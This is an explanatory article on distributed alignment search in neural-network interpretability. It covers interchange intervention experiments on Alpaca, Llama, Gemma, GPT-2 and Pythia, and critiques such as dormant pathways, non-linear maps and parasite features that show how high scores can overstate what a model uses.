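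The algorithms can predict different answers when a value from one input is swapped into another. Suppose the base question is whether $3.50 lies between $2 and $6, and the source question is whether $5 lies between $4 and $9. Both prices are above their lower bounds, so swapping in the source's result for that check should leave the answer at yes. In the midpoint algorithm, the answer is yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the width of the bracket. Swapping in the source's midpoint changes it from $4 to $6.50. The base's price is $3 from the new midpoint, and half the width is still $2, so the answer should change to no.

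| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price above lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above lower bound, below upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The bracket itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms always give the correct answer and Alpaca doesn't, so its 85% accuracy roughly limits the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) one can expect, although the score can go higher because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Both algorithms with boundary checks reached this limit, improving on a random rotation by 0.36 to 0.40. The other algorithms scored 0.70 and 0.72, but this was only about 0.1 better than a random rotation. The two boundary-check algorithms are compatible, since one contains the other's variable.

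Wu and colleagues found the strongest matches around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and later at the final token, just before the answer. This concentration in particular places also favours the boundary checks. Each variable needed 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

They also tested whether the alignments worked under new conditions. A rotation trained on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 did equally well on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", lowered the score by only a few points. This suggests that the subspace holds the result of a comparison regardless of the particular amounts or answer words.

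### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS to decide between two explanations of how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle, so it might move six steps around the circle to February. The researchers hypothesized that it instead adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 to a month.

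They began with the variables that both explanations share: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. If the base asks for two months after April and the source for six months after October, replacing the base's starting month with the source's should make the model answer "December". They ran the low-rank form of DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, with up to 16 dimensions for each variable. The table shows IIA on test pairs at layer 18, for the last token of the question.

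| Task | Starting value (%) | Amount added (%) | Result (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The first two columns come from just before the layer's MLP (a block of neurons that processes each token separately), and the last comes from just after it. IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points across the MLP, so the model seems to combine its inputs there. The researchers reported the subspace size with the best test score, which makes the figures slightly optimistic. For ordinary sums, the low scores in the first two columns may mean the model has already begun to mix the two numbers.

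To test whether the model adds or moves around a circle, the researchers swapped subspaces between tasks. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and it followed such swaps about as often as it normally answers questions about months correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, as predicted. Such swaps worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as successes. Calculations that end in the same month, such as those with totals of 3 and 15, produced different numbers, although they would share a position on a circle of 12 months.

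The model's errors also fit the addition hypothesis. It always answered month questions correctly when the total was 12 or less, but was right only 55% of the time when the total was higher and it had to convert, say, 14 to February. If the model were moving around a circle instead, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month.

The researchers also used the subspaces to find particular neurons. In the MLP of layer 18, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there, whose output pointed largely into the result subspace for ordinary sums. Switching these off lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds periodically as the total rises, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period jointly encode the total as an angle. So the total is a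 distributed variable, although a small group of neurons does much of the computation. *A geometric calculator*, an account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, describes the shared mechanism as a surprise.

The evidence is weakest for weekdays. Swaps between weekdays and sums gave sensible results only when the researchers assumed that the model counts Monday as 5. They inferred this number from the results and could not explain it. They also didn't study how the model converts a total back into a month, and they tested only one model.

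### Finding the right layer more cheaply

Even with these improvements, DAS has to run separately at every place where the variable might be. Chang and colleagues first narrow down the places with a quicker test called PLOT. It swaps whole layers between inputs and records how each swap changes the network's output, then does the same for each variable in the algorithm. It matches variables to layers with similar effects using optimal transport, a technique for pairing two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. DAS then needs to search only the matched layers.

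One test used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, answering multiple-choice questions. The variables were the position of the correct answer and its letter. A full DAS search took 510 minutes and reached an average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.896. When PLOT was used to choose the layers, the search took 25 minutes and reached 0.875.

PLOT can also work without DAS, by selecting single neurons and adjusting how strongly each swap changes them. On the hierarchical equality task, this scored 0.993 on new swaps, almost as high as DAS. The poor scores for single neurons in the 2023 experiment may therefore be partly due to its narrow search, which tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. However, two variables may share neurons in PLOT, so its selections are not strictly localist alignments.

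Rotations mattered more in Gemma. For the position of the correct answer, the best IIA from PLOT's sets of neurons was 0.763, compared with 0.922 for the full DAS search. In one run, PLOT used 512 neurons for this variable, while DAS needed 32 directions.

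## Does a high score prove that the model uses the variable?

If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicts, so researchers can control the network through the subspace they found. This doesn't prove that the network relies on that subspace when nobody intervenes. Since 2023, critics have described several ways in which swaps can succeed even though the network doesn't normally rely on the subspace.

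### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain one of them with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden neurons are

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

and the output is 2 · h2 + h3, which equals x. The signal travels through h3. The neuron h1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is 0 for every input.

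With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 moves the base equally far along both axes, to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h3 would also have given 5. The direction gets a perfect score, although it combines two neurons that normally contribute nothing to the output. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1). *Parasite Features* discusses evidence that interventions on real networks can also create unnatural activations.

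Transformers can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore have no effect on its output.

Makelov and his co-authors tested this model on indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and should complete it with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in that MLP and another just after it in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs.

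They then swapped the activation's value along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap makes the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the preference for the right name, measured in log odds. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
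| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| One DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The "ignored part" of the MLP direction has no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual-stream direction, it is the part that three attention heads ignore when they read the position signal. Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside the layer removed almost half of that preference. Removing the ignored part from the direction eliminated most of this effect, as in the copying network. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.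 They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They expect even genuine variables to have a part that later layers ignore, because inputs usually make activations vary partly along ignored directions. They apply the test to h3, the only neuron that carries the signal in the copying network. Removing the ignored part of h3 leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test rejects h3.

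The calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the formula for a swap assumes a length of 1. When the length is restored to 1, the output is 5 and h3 passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the example can't show whether the test is sound. Makelov and his co-authors concede that rotating the hidden layer would let the illusory direction take over h3's role. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

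The reply is stronger on the experiments. GPT-2 solves about 92% of the examples, so Wu and colleagues read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that log odds can change a lot when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log odds. But GPT-2 favoured the right name much more strongly than that, by about 33 to 1 on average, and cutting the log odds by 46.7% would leave about 6 to 1. The original paper also reported illusory directions for factual recall, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that the paper trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer.

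The two groups agree on where the signal is. Wu and his co-authors repeated the search and reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in the MLP. (Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the criticism.) A researcher who required a high IIA would not have claimed to find a variable in that MLP. But this requirement wouldn't have helped with the copying network, where the score was perfect.

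### Maps that do the algorithm's work

DAS usually searches only rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that use values the variables take on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. It makes five assumptions:

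1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation vector, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. After a swap, the mixed coordinates still identify the base input and the value taken from the source, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. The map can then send those coordinates to an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. This only requires that the network keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting".

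The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from a limited number of examples. To test this, the researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network, starting with the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, much as it had in deeper layers in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network stores the variables. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

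They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable was the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem covers only models that can solve the task, which untrained models can't, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

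According to Sutter and his co-authors, the original DAS paper had already found that untrained models with random weights sometimes scored above chance, even with maps no more powerful than rotations. Testing on random weights measures how well a map can score when the model has learned no algorithm. The Alpaca study used a different control, keeping the trained model and randomising only the rotation to measure how well the model scores without a learned map.

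Two of the Pythia results suggest ways to tell a real match from a manufactured one. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data, the non-linear map's IIA was low, so it had not found a general representation of name order. Linear maps also followed the model's ability much more closely. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. The linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Sutter and his co-authors lean towards the linear representation hypothesis for this case, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

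### Which maps should count?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an older objection by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that ordinary physical systems implement almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues still keep a broad definition. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, because one can set each variable separately and predict the result. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

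They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. By the same standard, a useful alignment map must put new inputs into the right variables without being fitted to those inputs. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

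The non-linear map for Pythia fails this test because it didn't work for new names. But it did work for new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs have to be. Researchers also can't use the standard to choose their maps in advance. Geiger and his co-authors expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the task.

Allowing only linear maps would be simpler, but some networks use non-linear codes. The clearest cases are the "onion" codes of small recurrent networks, which no rotation can separate. Researchers also reported a non-linear code for the board in a transformer trained on Othello, though later work found a linear one. Geiger and his co-authors write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model.

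*Parasite Features* expresses less confidence about linearity and cites several papers from 2026 as evidence of more complex encodings. One of them, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, isn't a counterexample, because DAS could capture its circular encoding of totals in a linear subspace. Linear maps therefore remain a reasonable starting point for language models. If they fail and a more flexible map succeeds, the encoding may be non-linear, or the flexible map may have created the match itself.

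Sutter and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that several algorithms can fit the same network, so restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

### Parasite features

Some of the same researchers have since shown that linear maps, too, can make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* starts from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". It then adds one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet a linear map can make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb, with "is" for a man and "are" for a woman.

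For a swap of one coordinate under a linear map, the formula is

h* = h(b) + ( r · (h(s) − h(b)) ) w

where r is the direction that the swap reads and w is the direction in which it moves the activations. The only requirement is that r · w = 1. The swap can therefore read the gender neuron and move the activations along the direction for number as well.

Suppose the number direction has the value −3 for a sentence about one man, and any value above zero produces a plural verb. Swapping in the gender from a sentence about one woman changes the gender neuron by 2. If w contains one part gender and two parts number, the swap adds 4 to the number direction, which rises to 1, and the verb becomes plural. A rotation is more restricted because r and w must be the same unit vector. If both sentences start at −3, a rotation that combines the two directions can add at most 1 to the number direction,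 so the verb stays singular.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always create such a match if one direction cleanly separates the two kinds of input, another steers the output, and inputs of the same kind lie close enough together. The two directions may be unrelated. For rotations, the proof requires the two kinds of input to be much further apart, because a rotation can't amplify the difference between them.

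Dormant pathways are a special case of this problem, in which part of the direction has no effect and the other part is normally inactive. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions, but for different purposes.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated the whole activation vector, then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and researchers swapped one of those two. In Pythia-1b, these maps made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, with strong effects across the layers. Pure rotations had some effect there but did worse. The researchers repeated the test on two other models and scored each swap by how far it shifted the log odds between the two verb forms:

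| Model | Best layer, rotation only | Best layer, rotation plus linear step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

For comparison, a genuine agreement variable in Pythia-1b scored 4.3. The GPT2-medium result matters most for DAS because pure rotations did just as well there. The researchers leave open whether those rotations found parasite features or worked in some other way.

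A false match suggesting that gender controls verb number is easy to dismiss because the hypothesis is implausible. The addition experiment is more worrying because it tested a plausible variable. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, gets 11, and carries a one to the tens column. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In a 2025 benchmark, researchers had proposed this variable for Llama-3.1-8B, which solves more than 99% of such sums, but had failed to find it with rotations.

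The more flexible maps seemed to find the carry. But the researchers could also train maps that used the carry to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and each reached at least 96.6% accuracy, even though addition doesn't use a carry that changes the answer by 7, for example. When they removed the two dimensions behind the original result, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

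The researchers also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. In both false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For genuine subject–verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Comparing the directions is a useful check, but right angles are only a warning sign. The paper gives no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated, and it relies partly on knowledge of the task. It also acknowledges that Llama may encode a real carry variable non-linearly.

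### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole activation vector at the same place, a check that needs no knowledge of the task. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. Swapping only a learned part of the vector often has a larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of the whole-vector swap. The results for GPT-2's residual stream followed the same pattern, with 140.7% for one direction and 123.6% for the whole vector.

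One part of an activation vector can have a larger effect than the whole vector because the rest of the vector shifts the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the separate effects of a vector's orthogonal parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. If the whole vector shifts the log odds by 2 and one part shifts them by 6, the remaining parts must shift them by about −4. The part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

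The usual training objective favours such parts. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches 1, so DAS can lower its loss by pushing the output further than the source input would. In one example, a small Qwen model judged a film review, and intervening on a single learned direction shifted the log odds three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

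The researchers then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This change brought the effect in the last activation vector before the output close to the target across fourteen models, and it removed most of the excess in earlier layers. With the old objective, DAS had shown effects even at some places where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect.

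IIA partly hides this inflation because it counts only whether the answer changed, so a swap that overshoots scores the same as one that barely succeeds. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the effect of the whole-vector swap next to every learned effect, and have released a software library that calculates the comparison.
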